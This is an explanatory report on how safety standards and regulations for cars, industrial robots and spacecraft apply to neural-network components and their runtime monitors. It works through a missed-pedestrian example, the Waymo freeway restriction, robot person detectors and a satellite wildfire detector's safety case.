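In Yang and Wang's driving simulation, the detector twice labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and the monitor raised no alarm. These errors occurred even though nothing had broken. A carmaker investigating such an error would consult four published standards, which cover different causes and require different evidence.

### One missed pedestrian under four standards

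| Standard | What it covers | How a missed pedestrian could fall under it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault corrupts the image, or a programming mistake deletes the detection | Fault-injection tests, hardware failure rates, requirements traced to code |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing has broken but the function is inadequate | The detector mistakes motionless people for statues | Known conditions that cause the error, tests in each, and a search for unknown ones |
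| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in vehicles | The training images showed too few motionless people | Data requirements, error rates for each kind of pedestrian, checks in service |
| UL 4600 | The content of a safety case for an autonomous product | The safety case has no argument about people who look like objects | A complete safety case, indicators that test its claims, independent assessment |

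Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The sum of the three digits gives the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A for a sum of 7 to D for a sum of 10. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management. Hitting a pedestrian can kill (S3), a city car meets pedestrians on nearly every trip (E4), and a driverless car has nobody on board to brake (C3), so this hazard is ASIL D.

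The list of hazards depends on what the car can do. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a driving model that accepts written instructions. Those instructions add hazards, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse towards someone. The safety case covers only a simulated car.

At ASIL D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. That figure does not include wrong answers from a neural network running on hardware that is working correctly. The ASIL D label means only that the electronics and code carry out the check reliably, so a supplier could truthfully apply it to a monitor that misses half of the detector's errors.

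ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a requirement between two independent parts. For an ASIL D requirement, the monitor and fallback can take on ASIL D while the neural network needs only ordinary quality management. This is a much larger reduction for the network than EASA currently offers in aviation. But each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone. A monitor that reads the detector's output can't do that if the detector misses a pedestrian. A separate laser-based detector with its own connection to the brakes might qualify.

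The statue error falls under ISO 21448, which covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers identify *triggering conditions*, such as a person standing still beside a monument, and test the car in each. They must also search for conditions that nobody has listed, usually by driving on public roads. If the manufacturer tolerates one dangerous miss in 10 million miles, then under the 3/n rule, its test cars must drive 30 million miles without one. The cars also need a second way of detecting pedestrians to reveal any misses.

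The standard's term for such a weakness is *functional insufficiency*. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used it in a July 2026 letter to driverless car developers. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the letter described cars that drove into emergency scenes or did not respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. By choosing this term, NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare edge cases.

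ISO/PAS 8800 extends the investigation to the training data. If motionless people make up 1% of the pedestrians in a test set, and the detector finds 90% of the motionless people and all of the other pedestrians, its overall detection rate is 99.9%, which hides the weakness. The developers would need a data requirement for motionless people, a separate error rate for them and a plan for detecting similar weaknesses once the vehicle is in service.

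Yang and Wang propose a way to connect these standards to a monitor. They derive its rules from ISO 26262 safety goals and the AI risks in ISO/PAS 8800, then try to break the rules with sensor faults, bad weather and unfamiliar data. Each alarm records the rule, the size of the violation and the signals responsible, so an auditor can trace its cause. The statue errors caused no alarms, so they have to be found another way.

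UL 4600 lists what a safety case must address, including machine learning, people's behaviour around the vehicle, maintenance and changes after release, but it does not set a maximum miss rate. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the statue error, an indicator could be how often the laser tracks a walking person whom the camera labelled as an object a few seconds earlier.

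### Type approval and self-certification

Standards become binding only through law or contract, and the law differs by market. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use *type approval*, in which vehicles must be approved before sale. The United States and Canada use *self-certification*, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply. The US regulator, NHTSA, can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and force recalls.

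A US safety standard must set objective requirements and include a test that gives a clear result. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests work well for brakes, but a safety case is harder to fit into this system because someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing.

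Existing US standards only partly cover failures to detect pedestrians. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA's proposal to update the brake standard for driverless cars kept the stopping distances, but NHTSA noted that the standard does not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment. A car that stops within the required distance but never detects the pedestrian would therefore comply. A separate standard, FMVSS No. 127, which NHTSA finalised in 2024, will require new light vehicles from 2029 to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. Its tests use dummies in a few set scenarios, so a car could pass them and still mistake a person beside a monument for a statue.

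### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two similar texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, which recognise each other's approvals under it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and it becomes binding in each country only once that country has put it into national law.

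Neither text binds a US manufacturer today, and Regulation 185 is not yet in force anywhere. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the article was published.

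Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain (ODD), including those that may ask a person to take over. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise the duties, which differ sharply from current US federal law:

| Duty | UN Regulation 185 | US federal law now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Required, and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" | Voluntary |
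| Safety management | Audited system covering the vehicle's whole life | Voluntary |
| Monitoring in service | Required, with a data recorder in each vehicle and annual reports | No specific duty for automated driving, but manufacturers must report known defects |
| Incident reports | Collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres and others, with some follow-up reports within 30 days | Certain crashes |

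If an ODD monitor fails to detect that the car has left its permitted conditions, the manufacturer may have to report the failure even if nobody was hurt. A false alarm that causes an emergency manoeuvre may also be reportable. The monitor's logs therefore need to show what it checked and why it intervened. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving, which excludes a monitor that adjusts its own thresholds on the road.

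The regulation does not specify how often a monitor may miss a pedestrian. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This means that a new kind of monitor could be approved before a fixed test exists for it, but also that two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

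The countries involved are still working on such problems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from an October 2026 meeting, including a British one that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. Three of the other papers bear directly on monitors:

- Japan wants to examine *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model may have no separate list of pedestrians for a monitor to check.
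- Britain is considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could spare the supplier repeated assessments, but suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The proposal concerns complete driving systems, so a company that sells only a monitor would still depend on its customer's safety case.
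- The European Commission tested warning signs of danger on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by following distance alone, a random crash looked more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. These indicators can reveal trouble before anyone is hurt, but a car can't calculate its distance to a pedestrian it has not detected.

### The European Union and the United States

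The EU already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which requires a safety management system, an assessment of the safety concept and in-service reporting. It originally limited approval to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon. A team developing a monitor for European cars should therefore prepare for both sets of rules, which require similar evidence.

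In the United States, a driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval for its driving software. A car without those controls may need an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach to exemptions, in which the manufacturer starts with limited operations and NHTSA can allow more as the system improves. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

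NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026, and Morrison aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends. In June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary oversight programme. It is also replacing its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, and plans chapters on safety cases and roadworks. The new guidance will also be voluntary.

The main federal requirement specific to automated driving is to report certain crashes, under a 2021 order. From June to December 2025, NHTSA received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls, although these figures also cover driver assistance systems. In May, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's cars after crashes that involved changing lanes and responding to partly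 hidden stationary objects.

Those reports can reveal patterns, but calculating a crash rate from the 517 crashes would also require the miles driven. The order also leaves out most of what a monitor developer wants to know. For example, it does not require a report when the detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, because there was no crash.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. According to Smart Cities Dive, the draft required manufacturers to write a safety case and submit it to NHTSA, but let them certify it themselves. It would also have stopped states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, with a possible exception for vehicles already in use. According to Congress Docket, the bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, but it is not law.

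The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that it had "grave concerns" about this expansion of federal authority (Brooks, 2026). The objection is strong if nobody outside the company has to accept the safety case. Supporters can reply that carmakers can't easily design one car for fifty sets of state rules. A federal review of the safety case would answer both concerns better than self-certification, but NHTSA would need enough specialists to do it.

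### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has the strongest safety record to test these rules against. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

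Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on the same roads have four injury crashes per million miles. They would have 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo would have about 194. A count of 194 varies randomly by roughly 27 in either direction, so the reduction would be between about 80% and 85%.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Police records miss some minor injuries, so Waymo's earlier comparisons raised the human crash rate to allow for this. If that adjustment made up a third of the human rate and was entirely wrong, the reduction would fall from 82% to 73%. If leaving out drunk, tired and distracted drivers halved the human rate, the reduction would instead fall to 64%. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear, so Waymo's cars probably do have fewer injury crashes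 on average.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, questions whether such an average is enough. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), written before Waymo published this figure, he argues that a lower overall crash rate can hide a higher risk for one group, such as pedestrians, and doesn't excuse driving that would be negligent if a person did it.

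Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, or about three per 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only just driven that far, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo waiting at a traffic light.

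Fleet mileage is much weaker evidence about a single monitor. Suppose the detector dangerously misses a pedestrian once per million miles, or 270 times in total, and one in ten uncaught errors causes an injury. Without a monitor, there would be 27 injuries. A perfect monitor would prevent all of them, and one that missed half of the errors would allow about 14. That difference is well within the random variation in the total of 194 crashes, so nobody could tell from the crash record whether the monitor caught every error or only half.

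The same fleet could still provide good evidence if the cars recorded enough data. Engineers could use other sensors and human reviewers to find the 270 errors, then run the current monitor on each recording. If it caught them all, its miss rate would be below about 1.1% by the 3/n rule, provided the errors were independent and the review had not overlooked the hardest ones. The replay would also test the software version the company wants to use, rather than the mix of versions behind the total mileage.

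### The freeway closure

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that several cars had driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Fortune that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused freeway rides nationwide, although California's order did not require this.

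The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because freeway construction zones make up a tiny part of Waymo's driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Suppose these zones account for one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 of the 270 million. At the illustrative human rate, human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars crashed a hundred times as often there, they would have about 11, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

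Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway rides earlier in 2026 after cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported in July. The repeated incidents suggest that the first correction did not cover enough kinds of closure, or that its tests did not sufficiently resemble real closures. The public record does not show whether a monitor was running or, if one was, whether it missed the closures or intervened too late.

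A road or lane closure is hard for an ODD monitor to detect because no ordinary sensor measures it directly. Maps can be out of date, and the car's own perception has to recognise traffic cones. If the monitor relies on a detector that misses the cones, both will treat the road as open. An independent check could use closure data from the road authority, but it would miss a police officer who has just stopped the traffic.

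Crash reporting is poorly suited to such a case because there was no crash. California could act because Waymo needs a state permit, which the DMV can restrict before anyone is injured. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer would have to report the incidents if the cars had left their ODD. Under the draft SELF DRIVE Act, Waymo might have argued that California had no power to impose the restriction.

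The same software drives every car in a fleet, so one weakness can appear in many cities at once. The European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the UN rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For a monitor, the plan would need to specify the measurement that triggers a restriction, the person who can impose it and the tests that must pass before the cars return.

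KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. A good test of the corrections would present the cars with several hundred realistic closures that the developers had not used for training, including some with missing cones, night work or police directing traffic. More miles on city streets would be poor evidence. Three hundred independent closures without a wrong entry would support an error rate below 1% per closure. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a large fleet, because with 1,000 encounters a day it could put ten cars a day among road workers.

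## Meeting robot and spacecraft requirements

A factory robot can perform its task badly and still be safe, because engineers equip it with *safety functions* that work regardless of what its controller commands. One such function stops the arm when someone opens the gate to its work area. Spacecraft rarely have people nearby, so the mission's owner mostly decides how much risk to accept.

### Grading a robot's safety functions

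A *protective stop* halts dangerous movement when a device such as a laser scanner detects a person. Engineers decide how reliable the stop must be by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could usually get out of the way. A fast robot arm can crush a hand, and workers approach it all day, but they can usually step back. Under ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, those answers give *performance level* (PL) d, on a scale from a to e.

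PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The alternative standard IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates. Many robot functions also need a *category 3* design, in which no single fault disables the function. For example, two separate circuits might each be able to cut power to the motors.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. The 2011 edition required just a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The old edition also required PL d and category 3 for nearly everything. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new one gives each function its own default level, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is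 PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop and for limiting the arm to 250 millimetres per second, but only PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop button, which is a backup that someone has to press. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only PL b.

Engineers usually keep these functions separate from learned control. Scanners, relays and brakes have known failure rates, and a reviewer can trace a simple stop circuit from the hazard to the test, but neither is true of a learned controller. As in runtime assurance, the separation also lets developers retrain the controller without having the stop approved again, but they must still check that the new behaviour creates no new hazards.

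### A person detector that slows an arm

Suppose a factory adds a ceiling camera and a neural network that detects people near a robot arm. The arm slows down when someone comes within four metres, so workers feel more comfortable and the arm makes fewer abrupt stops. A laser scanner near the floor still triggers a protective stop if anyone comes too close.

The scanner has to react while the person is far enough away. Ignoring margins for measurement error and outstretched hands, the distance it needs is

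distance = person's speed × (response time + braking time) + distance the arm travels before it stops.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second. If the scanner responds in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes in 0.6 seconds, the person covers 1.1 metres and the arm 0.8 before the arm stops, so the scanner's zone must extend 1.9 metres. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second and can brake in 0.1 seconds, 0.4 metres is enough.

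An engineer short of floor space will be tempted to use the smaller zone, expecting the neural network to have already slowed the arm. The network then becomes part of a safety function, even though nobody has changed its software. If the network misses someone, the arm is still moving at full speed when the scanner reacts, and has only 0.4 metres instead of the 1.9 metres it needs.

The two uses need very different evidence:

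| | Detector used for comfort | Detector used for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner zone | Large enough for an arm at full speed | Large enough only for a slowed arm |
| Effect of a missed person | An extra protective stop | A possible collision |
| Required level | None for the detector | PL d or SIL 2 by default |
| Detection | Enough tests to show that it is useful | A miss rate for each posture, type of clothing and degree of concealment, measured in this factory's lighting |
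| Timing | Average delay | Longest delay from image to slowed arm |
| Faults | Proof that the detector cannot block the scanner or raise the speed limit | Proof that a frozen image, dirty lens or crashed computer also slows the arm |
| Retraining | A check that it still works | New detection and timing tests |

The robot maker Mitsubishi Electric gives slowing the robot near an operator as an example of an optional function under ISO 10218-2. Designers may omit an optional function, but if they rely on it for safety, they still have to make it reliable enough.

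KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives one of the permitted SIL 2 targets as fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. Like the ASIL D target for cars, this figure covers only equipment failures, but it is still a useful benchmark for the network. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, the detector could miss only one approach in 23 million before its misses became more frequent than the permitted equipment failures. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of that miss rate would take 68 million approaches without a miss, or about nine months of continuous operation in 1,000 factories.

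If a detector used for comfort missed one approach in 100, it would cause one extra protective stop every ten hours, which the factory might not notice. Using it for comfort is the realistic way to put a research-stage detector into service. It also lets the team collect examples of real misses, because the scanner detects people the camera overlooked.

### Task success is a different measurement

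A humanoid robot that packs car parts on a production line might succeed 96% of the time. At one part per minute, it would fail 2.4 times an hour, over five million times the SIL 2 figure. But the comparison is unfair because most of those failures might be dropped or misplaced parts that hurt nobody.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that task completion rates mix safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour. A robot that packs a part correctly while swinging its elbow past a worker's head still completes the task, so even a 100% success rate would not show that the robot was safe. A safety assessor would need the hours of operation near people, the number and force of any contacts, and the performance level of the function that stops the robot.

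### Robots outside the usual standard

No published robot safety standard fully covers a humanoid robot on a production line. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its case for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

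The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. Cutting the power can make such a robot fall, so it needs a different protective stop from a fixed arm. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, and it was at the committee stage in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would be due around mid-2028. A second part will cover installing these robots in a particular workplace.

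Service robots work around the public, for example in homes or shops. The relevant standard, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and as of June 2026 its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO says the new edition bases safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety.

None of these standards explains in detail how to assure a neural network. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment. These correspond to the person detector's two uses. The report also covers using AI to design safety functions. The testing company Nemko notes that the report is guidance, not a set of requirements. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Comments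 on the draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon treat some learned safety components more strictly. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* stresses that there is no transition period in which both apply. Identical machines can therefore fall under different laws, depending on whether they reach the market before that date.

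Manufacturers can approve most machines themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". This category clearly includes a person detector that stops a robot arm and keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it includes a detector that finished learning before sale.

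The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks a fixed network still counts as evolving, because training is itself a form of evolution and its unpredictable results appear when the machine operates, whether or not learning continues. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this wider reading. The Regulation's rule on risk assessment gives some support to the narrower reading, which excludes fixed networks. As IBF Solutions quotes it, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and a fixed network has no intended evolution after sale. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer would still be wise to allow time and money for an outside assessor, because wrongly assuming that none is needed could keep the product off the market.

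A machine with a camera that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act where these cover the relevant requirements. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027, so for up to 18 months a manufacturer may have to satisfy an assessor without detailed AI requirements in place.

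ISO 10218 has a similar timing problem. The EU listed the 2025 edition under the Directive on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers will need a new listing under the Regulation to keep that presumption.

### Who sets the requirements for spacecraft

ISO 10218 excludes robots in space, and no authority certifies a satellite's software as EASA or the FAA certifies an aircraft's. Space agencies write their own standards and include them in their contracts. Commercial owners can adopt those standards, change them or write their own, although insurers and launch providers may add conditions.

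ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, divides software into four criticality categories. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Category | Worst effect of a failure | Possible learned component |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of life | Guidance for a craft approaching a crewed station |
| B | Critical, such as loss of the mission | Choice of a landing site on Mars |
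| C | Major damage to the mission's results | Deleting images that seem worthless |
| D | Minor or negligible | Deciding which images to send first |

A component can move down one category if something else compensates for its failure, such as separate hardware, an operating procedure or other software. Compensating software takes the higher category. A learned landing system could therefore be in category B while its monitor and fallback are in category A. This rule is more flexible than EASA's current position on aircraft. Grosvenor and colleagues also found learned components checked by independent monitors in spacecraft research.

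NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2, sort software into classes, with Class A for crewed spacecraft and Class B for most other flight software. Engineers decide separately whether a component is safety-critical. If it is, their tests must achieve full modified condition/decision coverage, the measure aviation uses at level A. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, lists the checks that software assurance staff perform alongside the developers. A monitor with fixed limits can meet these rules in the usual way, but full coverage of a neural network provides almost no useful evidence.

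European standards have the same weakness. Hedegaard, in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI*, writes that existing ECSS software standards do not easily accommodate machine learning. To help with this, ECSS (2024) published a handbook on qualifying learned components, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. The handbook treats a learned component as part of a system that also contains conventional software. It lists the ways machine learning can fail and provides an example table for analysing them. It also describes a *safety cage*, which ECSS illustrates with warning states that surround catastrophic ones, much like the inner and outer limits in ASTM's practice for aircraft.

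A handbook gives advice, so a mission still has to turn that advice into requirements in its contract. Thales Alenia Space (2025), a satellite manufacturer, has proposed doing this with checklists for each project phase and criticality category. It also proposes fitting AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about learned components, into the ECSS process.

### What spaceflight does to a monitor tested on the ground

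Radiation can change a monitor's stored limits without stopping the program. Suppose a monitor rejects an output if a reading is above 1.5, and stores that limit in 32 bits, as computers commonly do. If a particle flips the second bit, the limit is no longer a valid number. By convention, every "greater than" comparison with an invalid number is false, so the monitor accepts every output from then on and reports no error. If the rule were instead "accept only if the reading is at most 1.5", the same flip would make the monitor reject every output, which someone would notice. With a limit of 5, the flip would leave a value close to zero, and the monitor would reject the output for almost every positive reading.

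Tests on a computer without memory faults cannot show how flipped bits affect the monitor. The team has to flip bits deliberately in the monitor's limits, weights and program, and check what happens. Error-correcting memory helps, as does regularly comparing the limits with a protected copy.

Test data are scarce because a new camera has taken no pictures from orbit before launch. Developers instead use images from older satellites, which may differ in colour, sharpness and noise. An OOD monitor fitted to those images may reject all the new camera's images, just as the runway experiment's OOD monitor rejected nearly all images with light noise. The satellite monitor's thresholds may need resetting in orbit, so the mission plan needs to include a period in which the monitor runs without affecting the spacecraft and engineers check its decisions against downloaded images.

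A spacecraft's fallback has to work without a person because communication with Earth is limited. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so operators cannot help a lander during a seven-minute descent. A satellite in low orbit is much closer but may be in contact with a ground station for only a few minutes at a time.

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a small satellite that can send about 30 full images in an eight-minute pass, or the same number of text alerts in 0.12 seconds. This difference is a good reason to detect fires on board, but sending so few images makes missed fires hard to find. An image with no detected fire goes to the back of the download queue, and engineers may never see it. To measure the miss rate, they have to download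 a random sample of these images. If one in 1,000 contains a missed fire, they need about 3,000 images, or 100 full passes, for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Nobody can clean a spacecraft's lens or replace a failing sensor. A monitor that treats damaged pixels as unfamiliar input may raise more false alarms every year, and if each alarm puts the spacecraft into safe mode, the mission loses observing time. Operators therefore need a way to adjust or switch off the monitor by radio, with safeguards against mistaken commands.

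### What learned components have been allowed to do in orbit

European organisations have started or completed more than 300 studies of AI in space, according to ECSS, but the systems in operation are mainly on the ground. ECSS also says NASA's Perseverance rover uses AI heavily. The rover is a weak precedent for learned components because its self-driving software relies mainly on programmed geometric calculations to find rocks and slopes in pairs of camera images.

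Learned components have flown mostly on small satellites, usually with little authority:

| Mission | What the learned component did | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Φ-sat-1, European Space Agency, 2020 | Recognised clouds in images | Which images not to send to Earth |
| CogniSAT-6, in a test by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2025 | Recognised clouds ahead of the satellite | Whether to take a picture |
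| InnoCube, in a test by the University of Würzburg, 2025 | Turned the satellite to a chosen orientation | Commands to the wheels that rotate it |

An error in either of the first two could lose an image. The InnoCube controller had more authority because it moved the spacecraft, but it did so only during a short test on a small research satellite. None of these flights supports a claim about a learned component whose error could destroy a mission.

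### Craft Prospect's wildfire detector

The most detailed safety argument for a space system with a learned component is for a fire warning system that has not flown. Craft Prospect, a company in Glasgow, designed the system with eight small satellites, and researchers at the University of York helped the company apply AMLAS to the neural network that finds the fires. A York programme funded the work, separately from the company's projects for the European Space Agency (ESA). The network can only send an alert to the fire service, which decides how to respond and has other sources of information.

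The team identified two hazards. The service could miss a fire, or it could send firefighters to a fire that did not exist. The team then used the system's requirements to set requirements for the network. For example, the service had to locate a fire to within 200 metres. Each pixel covers 30 metres, so the network's outline of the fire had to be less than six pixels, or 180 metres, outside the true boundary. The network also had to find 95% of fires, to match FIRMS, NASA's existing fire detection service. These requirements applied in all the listed conditions, including farmland, forest, towns and different amounts of cloud.

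Craft Prospect trained the network on images of South America that the Landsat 8 satellite took in 2018. In the developers' own test on 1,000 small images, it missed eight fires and made no false detections. People from another organisation then chose new images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. The network failed on every urban image, making many false detections in each. It failed on only one of the other images, where it put a fire in the wrong place.

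The independent test therefore found a serious weakness that the developers' test had missed. The developers already knew that some hot spots in cities might be wrongly labelled "fire" in the training data, which may explain the result. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case must exclude urban areas. A simple ODD monitor could enforce this by comparing the satellite's known position with a map of towns. But the exclusion would also leave out fires at the edge of a town, which threaten the most people.

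In the final test, the intended onboard hardware processed real Landsat images of Oregon in a simulated mission. The network reported 921 fires. No reliable record existed of which fires were burning at that moment, so the team judged the results by eye, using three degrees of strictness:

| Judgement of unclear cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
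| Strict | 7 | 96 |

The network met the 95% requirement by any of these counts. The limit on false alarms was 52 a month, and the paper concludes that the network met it under the generous and moderate judgements and narrowly missed it under the strict one. That conclusion is too favourable, because 52 is the average monthly number of false alarms from FIRMS across the United States, where it reports about 5,000 fires a month. About 1% of FIRMS reports are therefore false, compared with 2.9% of the network's reports under the moderate judgement and 10.4% under the strict one. A monthly limit is also hard to compare with a test of simulated passes. If 27 false alarms came from a single pass, two such passes would exceed the monthly limit.

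The safety case was still useful because it stated the requirements and results clearly enough for a reader to find this problem. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* reports that the documents also helped the company explain the network to customers and partners.

### Flight heritage and other barriers

Craft Prospect's next product, the Context Imager, shows how much space companies value *flight heritage*, meaning that a component has already worked in space. The imager is a camera with a neural network that marks cloudy pixels. It looks ahead along the satellite's path, which leaves about 45 seconds to decide whether a picture is worth taking. The company planned to launch it in October 2026 on OPS-SAT VOLT, a mission it leads with support from ESA and the UK Space Agency.

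The company had built its own processor for the camera. To reduce the mission's risk, it instead chose another firm's processor that had already flown, according to CEOI's *Case Study Craft Prospect* (2026). This is sensible, because a processor failure could end the experiment before the network had processed any images. However, a successful flight will give some flight heritage to the camera and software but not to the company's own processor.

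Flight heritage is good evidence that hardware can survive launch and radiation, but for software it is evidence only for the conditions of the earlier flights. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because it reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Similarly, a cloud detector that works over Europe may fail over Antarctic ice, and its monitor's false-alarm rate may change too.

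Heritage is only one of the obstacles. Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, examines what keeps AI out of operational use in space and in new kinds of air transport. The guidelines come from ENFIELD, a European research project, and conclude that good technical performance is not enough. Developers also need:

- data that represent the real conditions, and tests of what happens when conditions change;
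- estimates of uncertainty, and outputs that are physically possible;
- decisions that people can explain, trace and oversee;
- a fallback that behaves predictably.

The wildfire project had the first of these problems when its network was given city images. The guidelines recommend runtime monitoring, early contact with regulators and gradual deployment. Monitoring can help with changing conditions and trigger the fallback, but it does little about the shortage of representative data, and a learned monitor also needs such data.

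## Building the assurance case

A team that has a requirement, test results and a fallback must still show that these together make a landing safe. An assurance case does this with claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, "The monitor rejects a bad runway box within half a second" is a claim, and a table of measured delays is evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why delays measured on that computer, with those images, should predict delays in flight.

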